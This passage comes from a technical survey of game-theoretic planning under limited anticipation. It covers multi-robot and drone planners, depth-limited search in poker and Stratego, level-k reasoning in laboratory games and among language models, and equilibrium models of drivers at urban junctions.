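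Planning for two robots typically took less than five seconds. Planning for three took between 4 seconds and almost 7 minutes on an open map, and in one case almost 9 minutes on a racetrack. Computing the network of movements for one overtaking scenario took several more hours, though robots of the same type can reuse it.

The test in step 3 is weaker than the definition of a Nash equilibrium because it leaves out any deviation that ends somewhere else, such as one that would take a racing car further along the track in the same time. In the crossroads and racetrack experiments, the published cost formula adds one unit per step and nothing for closeness. All paths of equal length therefore have the same cost, and step 3 rejects nothing.

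Nested search looks for the equilibrium with the lowest weighted total cost, so shifting weight from one robot to the other changes which goes first at a crossroads. Solvers that gradually improve a starting plan don't offer this control. In a narrow overtaking scene, Engle and colleagues show such a solver converging to an equilibrium in which the faster robot stays behind, while nested search finds one in which it overtakes.

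Restarting iterated best response from several sets of plans is a simpler remedy. Suppose the ten agents who earlier chose between shared connections costing 10 and 1.01 all start on the expensive one. The procedure then stops immediately, at almost ten times the lowest total cost. If it is restarted once with each agent on a random connection, and the agents revise one at a time in random order, they all end up on the cheap one more than 99% of the time. In other games, good equilibria may be harder to reach, and restarts multiply the computing time unless they run in parallel.

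Agents also need a way to compare the results and agree on one, which is difficult when their preferences are private. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) deals with such a case. It applies a distributed form of iterated best response, among other methods, to encounters between ships. Each ship puts its legal duties above its private aims. Some duties have no order of priority between them, so a ship cannot reduce an outcome to one number, and the ships cannot rank equilibria by the usual sum of utilities.

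Lercher and colleagues tested seven encounters with up to four ships. They judged the equilibria by whether ships broke traffic rules unnecessarily, and found that every violation was either forced by the ranking of duties or impossible to avoid with the available manoeuvres.

Failing to agree on an equilibrium can be worse than not computing one. When Engle and colleagues had robots carry out plans from different equilibria, most of the tested cases ended in collisions. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision when each robot replanned at every step using the equilibrium that was best for itself. Replanning helps a car with a simple forecast because each new observation corrects the forecast, but here each robot recalculated its own preferred equilibrium and planned as if the others would follow it.

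### Drone teams with few samples

Drone teams that plan by sampling can vary anticipation more gradually. In the information-limited planner of Xu and colleagues, $\beta$ sets how strongly a drone favours the better action sequences among those it draws from its default policy. They had six or eight simulated drones swap places with the drone opposite, 6 metres away, and ran each setting 50 times.

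In one experiment, all drones but one had $\beta = 0.05$, and every drone knew the others' values. At $\beta = 0.01$, the remaining drone took a detour above the group. At $\beta = 0.13$, it flew almost straight and made the others move aside. The drone got more of the space when it was more rational (higher $\beta$), partly because the others expected it to hold its course. This does not show that the group as a whole came closer to an efficient outcome.

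When all drones had the same $\beta$, raising it shortened the average flight with many samples but lengthened it with few. The number of samples needed for stable plans also grew with $\beta$ and with the number of drones. A planner with little computing time should therefore optimise less sharply by using a lower $\beta$, even if its model of the game is exact.

A better default policy reduces the number of samples needed. Pushp, Xu and Liu, in *Coordination of Bounded Rational Drones through Informed Prior Policy*, trained a policy to fly a single drone to a goal in empty space and used it in place of random actions. They tested five drones among obstacles with 400 samples, using a scale where 0 means no better than random flight and 1 matches a plan computed with a very large number of samples.

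| Obstacles | Random default | Trained default |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Dense | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The trained policy had never encountered obstacles or other drones, so its advantage comes from knowing the way to the goal rather than from anticipating other drones. In mixed groups, drones using the random default also did better when more of the others used the trained policy. Pushp and colleagues suggest that the better-informed drones narrow the search for the rest, but they ran each setting only ten times and did not test this explanation.

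### What the experiments measure

These experiments use such different measures that it is hard to compare their savings.

| Experiment | Computing cost reported | How quality was judged |
|---|---|---|
| Drone races | 20 plans per second | Races won and final lead |
| Values learned from solved games | Up to 0.10 seconds per plan | Races won, gridlock |
| Level-k cars at junctions | None | Collisions and deadlocks |
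| One-step equilibrium | 1 second per scene | Appearance of the paths |
| Nested search | Milliseconds to 9 minutes | No cheaper path to the same end point |
| Drone teams | Number of samples | Distance flown, or score against a longer computation |

None of them gives both a running time and how much an agent could gain by deviating. Nested search comes closest because it checks for profitable deviations, but only among those that reach the same end point.

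The deviation gain matters especially in racing. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium plan limits how much any opponent can gain against it. A high win rate against a planner with a crude forecast does not establish such a limit, because a different opponent might exploit the sideways blocking that worked against the first.

Measuring this gain need not take long. At the junctions Tian and colleagues studied, it would require comparing only 1,296 action sequences per car for one planning window, with the other cars' actions held fixed. A drone race would require one more optimisation per drone, although a solver that finds only nearby improvements would give only a lower bound on the gain.

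## Depth-limited search in poker and other games with hidden information

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the most informative test of a poker program is how much the best possible opponent could win from it. Researchers have run versions of this test on programs that look only a few moves ahead. Such programs came much later in poker than in chess because, when players' cards are hidden, the position where the search stops has no fixed value.

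### Correct values that give the wrong answer

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a modified game of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes 1 point from the loser, or 2 points if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. The table shows player 1's points.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
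|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mixture, every choice earns 0 on average.

Suppose player 1 looks only one move ahead, so its search stops right after its own choice. It needs a value for the position that follows each of rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 replies with its equilibrium mixture, all three positions are worth exactly 0, so player 1 has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. It might choose rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, as in a version of the example in Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. Player 2 can then switch to paper and win an average of 0.6 points per game.

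In chess, exact equilibrium values at the cut-off would be enough to find the best move. Here the zeros are correct only while player 2 keeps to its equilibrium mixture. Player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 chooses rock, which is what player 1 is trying to decide. Using a single value per position therefore means assuming that the opponent will play a fixed strategy after the cut-off.

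### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues give the opponent one extra move at the cut-off, a choice among several complete strategies for the rest of the game, called *continuation strategies*. In the example, these are "rock", "paper" and "scissors", and each column of the table lists the values under one of them. Player 1 now has to find a mixture that does well against all three, and the best is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

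The opponent must make the same choice in all positions it cannot tell apart. Otherwise it would pick the best reply to cards it has not seen.

Brown and colleagues prove that this method finds part of an equilibrium of the whole game if the list contains every deterministic continuation and the values are computed assuming that player 1 follows an equilibrium after the cut-off. A search that starts in the middle of a game must also ensure that the opponent could not have gained by steering the game to that point.

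A complete list is far too long in poker, so the program uses a short one:

1. Before play, compute a rough equilibrium of a simplified version of poker, called the *blueprint*.
2. Prepare a few continuation strategies for the opponent.
3. Estimate how each one would fare from each position at the cut-off, with the program itself following the blueprint.
4. During play, solve the short game in which the opponent chooses a continuation at the cut-off, and take the next action.
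5. Solve a new short game after the opponent's next action.

The quick way to do step 2 is to distort the blueprint. For example, the program multiplies every probability of folding by ten and rescales, so an opponent that folded 10% of the time, called 60% and raised 30% folds 53% of the time. Other versions call or raise more often. The slower way is to solve the short game against the blueprint alone, compute an approximate best response to the solution, add it to the list and repeat.

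This is still limited anticipation, because the program allows the opponent to adapt after the cut-off only by choosing from the list, and it assumes that its own later play will not change in response. However, the opponent can choose separately in every situation it can distinguish, so even a list of ten strategies gives it $10^{100}$ combinations across 100 situations.

A badly chosen list can mislead the program. If the list in the example contained only rock and paper, player 1 would choose paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, expecting to win 0.4 points per game. An opponent who played scissors would instead win 1.6 points per game.

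### How much the extra continuations help

The *exploitability* of a plan is how much less it earns against its worst opponent than an equilibrium plan would earn against its own worst opponent:

$$e(\pi_1) = \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The mixture with 80% rock has an exploitability of 0.6. Exploitability is the two-player zero-sum form of deviation gain. The amounts each player could gain by deviating add up to the sum of the two plans' exploitabilities, so a small deviation gain guarantees that both plans are hard to beat. This guarantee does not hold in games like the merge.

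Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 per hand a sizable margin, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand.

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in a version of poker with only two betting rounds, which is small enough for exact best responses to be computed. The first player bet three quarters of the pot, but the blueprint covered only bets of half the pot or the whole pot. The second player searched for a response, looking ahead only to the end of the first betting round.

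With one continuation, the search was more exploitable than treating the bet as one of the two expected sizes. With more continuations it was clearly less exploitable, and with 16 it came close to a program that had computed a strategy for this bet in advance. Solving to the end of the game would have reduced exploitability slightly further, but the game to solve would have been about 10,000 times larger.

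The full two-player game, *heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em*, is too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. Brown and colleagues instead tested their program, Modicum, against the winners of the 2016 and 2018 computer poker competitions. Modicum used ten continuations at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second, and it solved the last two rounds to the end of the game. The table shows its winnings with 95% margins of error.

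| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search, one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search, several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Modicum's wins were statistically significant but small. Against Baby Tartanian8, search alone accounted for 47 of the 63 by which Modicum improved on the blueprint, and the extra continuations added the other 16. Against Slumbot, the margins of error are too wide to confirm that the extra continuations helped. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, recommended accepting it but wanted a more explicit evaluation of such implementation details.

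The savings in computation were much larger than the winning margins.

| Program | Computation before play | Memory | During play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2 million core-hours | 18 terabytes | Looks up its strategy |
| Slumbot | 250,000 core-hours | 2 terabytes | Looks up its strategy |
| Modicum | 700 core-hours | 16 gigabytes | 4 cores, 20 seconds per hand |

Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, took 3 million core-hours to prepare and ran on 1,200 cores. Brown and colleagues think it was probably stronger than Modicum. Libratus played the first half of each hand from a stored strategy and searched only in the second half, always to the end of the hand.

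### Values that depend on what each player may hold

A program can also keep a single continuation rule but let the value at the cut-off depend on how the players got there. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, the value after player 2's best reply is

$$v(r, p, s) = \min(p - 2s,\; 2s - r,\; 2r - 2p)$$

The mixture with 80% rock has a worst-case payoff of −0.6. The highest possible worst-case payoff is 0, which comes from playing 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, so a search that looks one move ahead now finds the equilibrium.

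*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to poker. A player's *range* gives the probability that the player holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. DeepStack's neural network takes both players' ranges, the pot size and the public cards, and estimates the value of every hand to each player.

The search must include hands that the program knows it does not have. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) explains that a player who holds two kings and searches only positions with that hand is in effect planning against an opponent who knows its cards. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that public information is necessary and sufficient context for computing the right values at the cut-off.

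Whenever DeepStack has to act, it does the following:

1. Recall its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, how much the opponent could expect to win with it.
2. List the possible actions up to the cut-off, with only a few bet sizes.
3. Start with some strategy for both players, and repeatedly shift probability towards actions that would have done better. The ranges at the cut-off change each time, so ask the network for new values.
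4. Choose an action, update the stored range and values, and discard the rest of the strategy.

If the network's values are off by less than $\epsilon$ and step 3 runs for $T$ rounds, Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability is less than

$$k_1 \epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. Running four times as many rounds halves the second term but does nothing about errors in the network.

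Searching only four actions ahead reduces the game from $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about $10^7$, which DeepStack can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card. However, the theorem does not cover the restriction on bet sizes.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Brown and colleagues point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

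Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against *local best response*, an opponent that has access to a program's whole strategy and picks the best reply on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. It won more than 3,000 per hand from each of four earlier programs, which would have lost less by folding every hand. It lost more than 350 per hand to DeepStack. This does not show that DeepStack's exploitability was close to zero, because a stronger opponent might still have found a weakness. In the published version of the Modicum study, two forms of local best response with restricted bet sizes also lost heavily to Modicum.

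DeepStack's more flexible values take more computation. Its network must supply new values in every round of step 3, whereas Modicum calculates the values at the cut-off once per search. Training DeepStack took more than a million core-hours, partly because each training example required solving a poker situation for an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues estimate that solving for an equilibrium takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding a best response. But DeepStack does not need a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium.

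### Fog of War chess and Stratego

Neither method extends easily to games with much more hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A player often has to consider a million possible positions. If both players also account for what each knows about the other's knowledge, the number of positions to consider can exceed $10^{18}$.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that samples a few hundred of the positions that fit its own observations instead of listing that larger set. It adds them to what remains of its previous search, then looks for an equilibrium while extending the most relevant lines of play. Obscuro drops a position from the search if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out.

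This limits how deeply the program reasons about knowledge, much as an I-POMDP limits nested beliefs. Such a limit can matter, because very high orders of belief completely changed the equilibrium in the email game. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no worst-case guarantee.

Obscuro also uses a single value for each position at the cut-off. The value comes from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine that evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board. The rock-paper-scissors example shows why using a single value is unsound in principle, and Zhang and Sandholm suggest continuation strategies as a possible remedy.

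Even so, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4 on a six-core desktop computer. It scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. Its average search is almost 11 moves deep, counting both players' moves, so it can plan many bluffs before it relies on Stockfish's values.

Doubling the thinking time helped less as the time grew. A version with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against one with half that time, while a version with 16 seconds scored 52.3% against one with 8. Zhang and Sandholm also found that the computed strategies were typically about half a pawn from equilibrium within the shortened game. This measurement leaves out errors from dropped positions and from Stockfish's values.

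In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, which allows more than $10^{33}$ configurations. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program called Ataraxos that first learns a strategy by playing against itself. During a game, it refines each move with a simpler search than Obscuro's:

1. Use a neural network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, many times over.
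2. For each possible move, play the game forward from these guesses, with the learned strategy making the moves for both sides.
3. Stop after 40 moves, estimate the value of each resulting position and average the estimates.
4. Shift probability towards the moves with higher averages, with a penalty for departing from the learned strategy, and draw a move.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. This makes the match a better test of exploitability than a series against unprepared opponents, but it cannot establish an upper bound on exploitability, because one player may miss weaknesses that exist.

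Sokota and colleagues also varied the search and measured strength in Elo, where a 100-point lead normally corresponds to an expected score of 64%. They caution that Elo is less reliable for Stratego.

| Search | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 10 moves deep, 200 simulated games | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 10 moves deep, 1,000 simulated games | 0.46 | 2,189 |
| 40 moves deep, 1,000 simulated games | 1.26 | 2,218 |
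| Same, but free to depart from the learned strategy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Even the shallowest search gave more than half of the total gain. The margins of error for 10 and 40 moves overlap, so the benefit of the greater depth is uncertain.

In the last row, the penalty for departing from the learned strategy is zero, and the program plays much worse than it does with no search. Steps 1 to 3 use a fixed forecast in which the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of this forecast opponent that real opponents do not share. The penalty is a KL divergence, as in the information-limited planners described earlier, but here it protects the program from errors in its forecast.

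Training Ataraxos took less than $8,000 worth of computing. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind that did not search, took $3 million to $4.5 million worth.

A program can also search without being given the rules of the game. Kubíček and Lisý's program learns a model of the game from experience and groups similar hidden situations to keep the search manageable. In large games, it won up to 80% of the time against an agent trained by the same method but without search. But strong play does not always require search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), a program trained only by playing against itself beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

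### More players, or interests that only partly conflict

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium can do badly if the others do not play theirs. In the go-or-yield merge, each car has an expected payoff of 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium, where both go half the time. If one car goes half the time but the other always goes, the first car's expected payoff falls to 0.3. It could guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by going one sixth of the time, but that strategy is not part of any equilibrium.

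Exploitability also no longer has a clear meaning. Different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, so there is no single result to compare a plan with. With three or more players, an equilibrium does not protect a player against two others who change their plans together.

The search methods can still produce strong play. In 2019 Pluribus, which used depth-limited search, beat 15 top professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker, with one copy of the program playing five humans at a time. It cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. Brown notes that the algorithms work well in this game even though an equilibrium might not be worth playing. But six-player poker is close to pure conflict, since whatever one player wins, the others lose.

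Continuation strategies need further changes to work in a game such as the merge. In two-player poker, the opponent's best continuation is always the program's worst, so the program needs only its own payoffs. At a merge, a planner that assumed the worst continuation would predict that the other driver will cause a collision on purpose. To predict which continuation the other driver prefers, the planner would need that driver's utilities. If each driver's best continuation depended on the other's, the planner would also have to choose between equilibria at the cut-off.

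Sokota and colleagues tested their search in Hanabi, a card game in which all players work together and see everyone's cards except their own. The average score rose with each additional player who used search. When every player used it, three-player teams got a perfect score in 90% of games and five-player teams in 58%. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the program with search beat both the version without it and the best earlier programs.

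These games lack the main difficulty of a merge, which is agreeing on who goes first. In Hanabi, the players have the same goal and use the same learned strategy, so they already agree on which equilibrium to play. In dou dizhu, teammates share a goal, and the two sides' goals are directly opposed.

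## How far people anticipate, in the laboratory and on the road

An equilibrium plan is safe against any opponent in two-player poker, but in most other games its value depends on what the others do. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the merge. We can call the two actions "go" and "yield". A player who goes gets 5 if the other yields and −8 if both go. A player who yields gets 1 if the other also yields and 0 if the other goes. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes a third of the time.

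Suppose one player knows nothing about equilibria and goes half the time. On average, the other player loses 1/6 if it plays the equilibrium mixture but gains 1/2 if it always yields. A level-1 player, which expects a random opponent, always yields, so here it does better than the equilibrium player despite reasoning less. The right order of anticipation for a planner therefore depends on how far the others anticipate, and experiments are needed to determine this for human opponents.

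### Guesses and requests

In the *guessing game*, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If level-0 guesses average 50, level-k players guess

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

as Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) set out in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*. That is 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3. According to Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, first-round guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment clustered near 37. With an average of 37, the winning number is about 25. An equilibrium player misses it by 25 and a level-2 player by less than 3.

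Duffy and Nagel examined first-round guesses again in 1997. They classified 73% of players as level 1 or 2 and fewer than 5% as level 3, according to *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026).

In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated people's levels across many games and groups using the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reports that an average level of 1.5 often predicted people's choices well. With the usual Poisson distribution, that average puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels. It predicts an average guess of 33.5 in the guessing game, while an average level of about 1.1 would give Nagel's average of 37.

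The 11–20 game separates the levels more clearly. It pays a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player, so if level-0 players ask for 20, a level-k player asks for $20-k$. Arad and Rubinstein had 108 students play it for shekels in 2012. The last row of the table shows what each request would have earned on average against these students.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
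|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Average earnings | 14.2 or less | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

In the experiment, 73% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19 shekels, compared with 45% in equilibrium. A player who followed the equilibrium mixture would have earned 20.3 shekels on average, barely more than the 20 that anyone can get for certain. A player who always asked for 17 would have averaged 23.0.

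Limited anticipation earns a planner more than equilibrium play only if the planner stops at the right level for the people it meets. Level-1 and level-2 players would have earned 20.2 and 20.4, about the same as at equilibrium. A request for 17 would have earned more, because it is one below the 18 that nearly a third of the students chose.

### The same person at different levels

The right level of anticipation for one game may be wrong for another. Arad and Rubinstein gave 72 other students a version in which a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. Nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium, so the equilibrium stays the same, but requests for 19 rose from 12% to 47% and requests for 17 fell from 32% to 10%. Arad and Rubinstein attribute the shift to high numbers being more noticeable and more profitable under the new rule. A planner that had learned from the original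 game to ask for 17 would have earned 21.4 against these students, while asking for 18 would have earned 27.4.

Those were different students, but the same person can also change levels between games. Hyndman and colleagues (2022), whose study Gill and Rosokha describe, divided people into "stayers", whose beliefs fit the same level in every game, and "movers", whose level changed. The stayers were at level 1, and the movers tended to be higher. So people who reason further tend to be harder to predict from their play in another game. This fits Alaoui and Penta's model, in which people think one step further only when the stakes justify the effort.

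This is a serious objection to treating a level as a fixed property of a driver or a card player. It would matter less if the average level were stable across games, even though individuals' levels varied. To test this, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 variants of the 11–20 game, with different ranges, bonuses and rules for winning the bonus, and drew a random sample. 4,249 people played 1,490 of the games, about three per game.

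Manning and Horton compared two predictions made without any data from the new games: a cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5, and a Nash equilibrium in which players choose at random 20% of the time. Their results imply that the noisy equilibrium gave people's actual choices about 7% more probability on average. Both did worse than treating every permitted number as equally likely, which gave the actual choices 13% more probability than the noisy equilibrium and 21% more than the cognitive hierarchy.

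The scoring method heavily penalizes putting high probability on the wrong action, which favors a prediction that always spreads its probability widely. Many of the games also had several equilibria (one had 10,051), so the equilibrium prediction relied on a rule for selecting one. Even so, a planner that applies an average level of anticipation from published experiments to an unfamiliar game may predict people's behavior no better than an equilibrium would.

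### Plans for a whole repeated game

Driving and bargaining involve many moves, so a laboratory test with a single choice doesn't fully capture them. Gill and Rosokha studied levels of reasoning about complete plans in a repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each round, if both players defect, each gets 25 points. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12. If both cooperate, each gets 32, 40 or 48, depending on the experimental group. After every round there is a 75% chance of another.

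In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 such matches against changing opponents. Before each match, a student chose one of ten strategies, such as "always defect" or "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last matches, students also estimated how many others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

The estimates are needed because players at different levels can make the same choice. A level-1 player expects opponents to choose among the ten strategies at random, while a level-2 player may expect them to always defect. When the payoff from cooperation is only 32, "always defect" is a best response in both cases. Gill and Rosokha therefore classified students by their choices and beliefs together, allowing a loss of about 11% of the best possible payoff in each.

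| | First match | 25th match |
|---|---|---|
| Fits level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Fits level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students moved from level 1 towards level 2 with experience. Among students who fitted only one of the two levels, those who scored higher on a logical reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation. Both findings held when Gill and Rosokha changed the permitted loss. The percentages are less certain, because they chose the loss that let them assign the most students to a single level. Even with that loss, about a third of the students fitted neither level.

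Gill and Rosokha did not look for levels above 2, and their level 2 overlaps with equilibrium. One student chose "always defect" and was certain that everyone else would too. They count this as level 2, but a player would choose and believe the same in the equilibrium where everyone always defects. Some of the movement towards level 2 may therefore be students learning to play an equilibrium.

Whether students cooperated depended on the payoffs as well as their level. In a wider classification that assigns the "both" group to one level or the other, 84% of level-2 students always defected in the first match when cooperation paid 32. When it paid 48, no level-2 student chose a strategy that starts by defecting. Sustained cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria of this game, and the payoffs affected which one level-2 students moved towards.

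The students seem to have been worse at forecasting than at optimising. In the first match, about half chose a strategy that earned at least 95% of what was possible given their own beliefs. In terms of Gui and Taşkesen's three conditions for a Nash equilibrium, the students had expectations and responded to them well, but their expectations were often wrong. For a planner that shares the road with such people, it is more reasonable to assume that they pursue their interests than that they predict each other correctly.

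### Language models as players

Levels estimated for people do not carry over to language models, which also differ greatly from each other. Liu and colleagues fitted cognitive hierarchies to six older models, including GPT-4o, in 15 small games and found average levels between about 0.4 and 1.25. Manning and Horton report that GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs of the 11–20 game. Telling copies of it to reason at different levels, in proportions fitted to Arad and Rubinstein's students, produced a spread of requests much closer to that of human players. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models up to level 10, far above the levels people usually reach. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model came within one level of the correct response in at least 80% of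 trials in every game. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past actions, accuracy ranged from 80–90% in a variant of the 11–20 game to under 3% in a bargaining game, even when the actions contained little noise. Teo found that the older Qwen 2.5 models keep one level throughout a repeated game, whereas people adjust. Teo also cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, compared with 37 for people. A planner that uses a language model to predict people may therefore overestimate how deeply they reason.

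### Twenty-five models of drivers at one junction

Drivers have more practice at merging and turning than students have at the 11–20 game, so they may play closer to equilibrium. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games Under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki examined this using drone footage of 3,913 road users (3,649 in vehicles and 264 pedestrians) at a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada.

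Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game each second for every turning vehicle, in which drivers plan the next five seconds. Each driver first picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or starting the turn, and then a path and speed for carrying it out. The utility rewards progress and penalises small gaps and failures to give way to pedestrians. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights by hand.

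The study compared three kinds of model for how drivers choose a manoeuvre. In the first, all drivers are level-0, which means they ignore the others' interests and pick either the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome or the one that is safest in the worst case. The second mixes level-0 and level-1 drivers. In the third, drivers pick manoeuvres from a Nash equilibrium but make errors, and the more utility an error would lose them, the less often they make it. Combining these with different assumptions about how drivers consider paths gave 25 models.

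The noisy equilibrium fitted best, provided that drivers were assumed to consider several possible paths for each other vehicle, including the extremes of what was physically possible. It also best predicted the behaviour of drivers left out of the fitting. But when drivers were assumed to consider only one typical path for each other vehicle, it predicted worst of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend a level-0 or level-1 model for a planner that can consider only one path per vehicle.

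The comparison has two weaknesses. First, when a game has several equilibria, the equilibrium model treats a manoeuvre that belongs to any of them as free of error. At a junction where either car could go first, a driver who goes and a driver who waits both count as playing an equilibrium. This makes the model look more accurate than it is when models are judged by the size of drivers' errors, though the effect is smaller when they are judged by the probability they gave to the observed manoeuvre. Second, no model included level-2 drivers. The equilibrium model did better than models in which drivers reason through at most one round, but a model with a second round might have done as well.

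Differences between situations were also larger than differences between models. For example, drivers' behaviour matched the predictions much more closely when they were completing a right turn than when they were approaching a left turn. For drivers with aggressive trajectories, a level-0 model fitted better on average than the noisy equilibrium. The laboratory objection applies here too, because a driver who seems to be at equilibrium in one part of a junction may not be in the next.

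### Equilibrium against fixed forecasts in Washington

Khakpour, Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (October 2026), changing only whether the cars anticipate each other's responses. They used recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C., and kept another 96 for a separate test.

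Each simulated vehicle has a cost for missing its preferred speed, leaving its lane, accelerating or steering hard, following too closely and getting near crossing traffic. Ten settings, such as the preferred speed and the weight on following distance, describe each driver. Khakpour and colleagues fitted them by solving the game again and again until the simulated paths matched the recorded ones. They then built three versions of the model:

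1. In the *equilibrium* version, the vehicles' plans are approximately best responses to each other. The solver finds them by repeatedly replacing the game with a linear-quadratic one.
2. In the *independent* version, each vehicle plans against a fixed forecast in which every other vehicle drives to its destination at its preferred speed and ignores everyone else.
3. In the *cooperative* version, all vehicles together minimise the sum of their costs.

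All three versions have the same costs, solver and time limits, and Khakpour and colleagues fitted each separately. The independent version is a level-1 planner, and its forecast resembles the solo racing line that Papuc and colleagues tested.

To predict a new vehicle's path, each version received only the vehicle's starting position and speed, its route and the average settings of similar drivers. The table shows the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions at the same moment, over about eight seconds of driving. The figures come from a tenfold cross-validation, which leaves each vehicle out of the fitting once. Two other models serve as references: SUMO, a standard traffic simulator with rules for following and giving way, and SMIRL, which learns one set of preferences for all drivers and assumes that other vehicles keep their velocity.

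| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle to interact with | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 7.45 m | 7.62 m | 7.16 m |
| Independent | 7.78 m | 8.09 m | 7.23 m |
| Cooperative | 7.77 m | 8.04 m | 7.31 m |
| SMIRL | 8.38 m | 8.55 m | 8.10 m |
| SUMO | 11.06 m | 10.68 m | 11.72 m |

Full mutual anticipation reduced the error by 0.33 metres, or about 4%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.44 metres. As we would expect, the reduction was larger for vehicles with someone to interact with (0.47 metres) than for the rest (0.07 metres). On the 96 separate vehicles, the error was 7.42 metres for the equilibrium version and 7.79 metres for the independent version.

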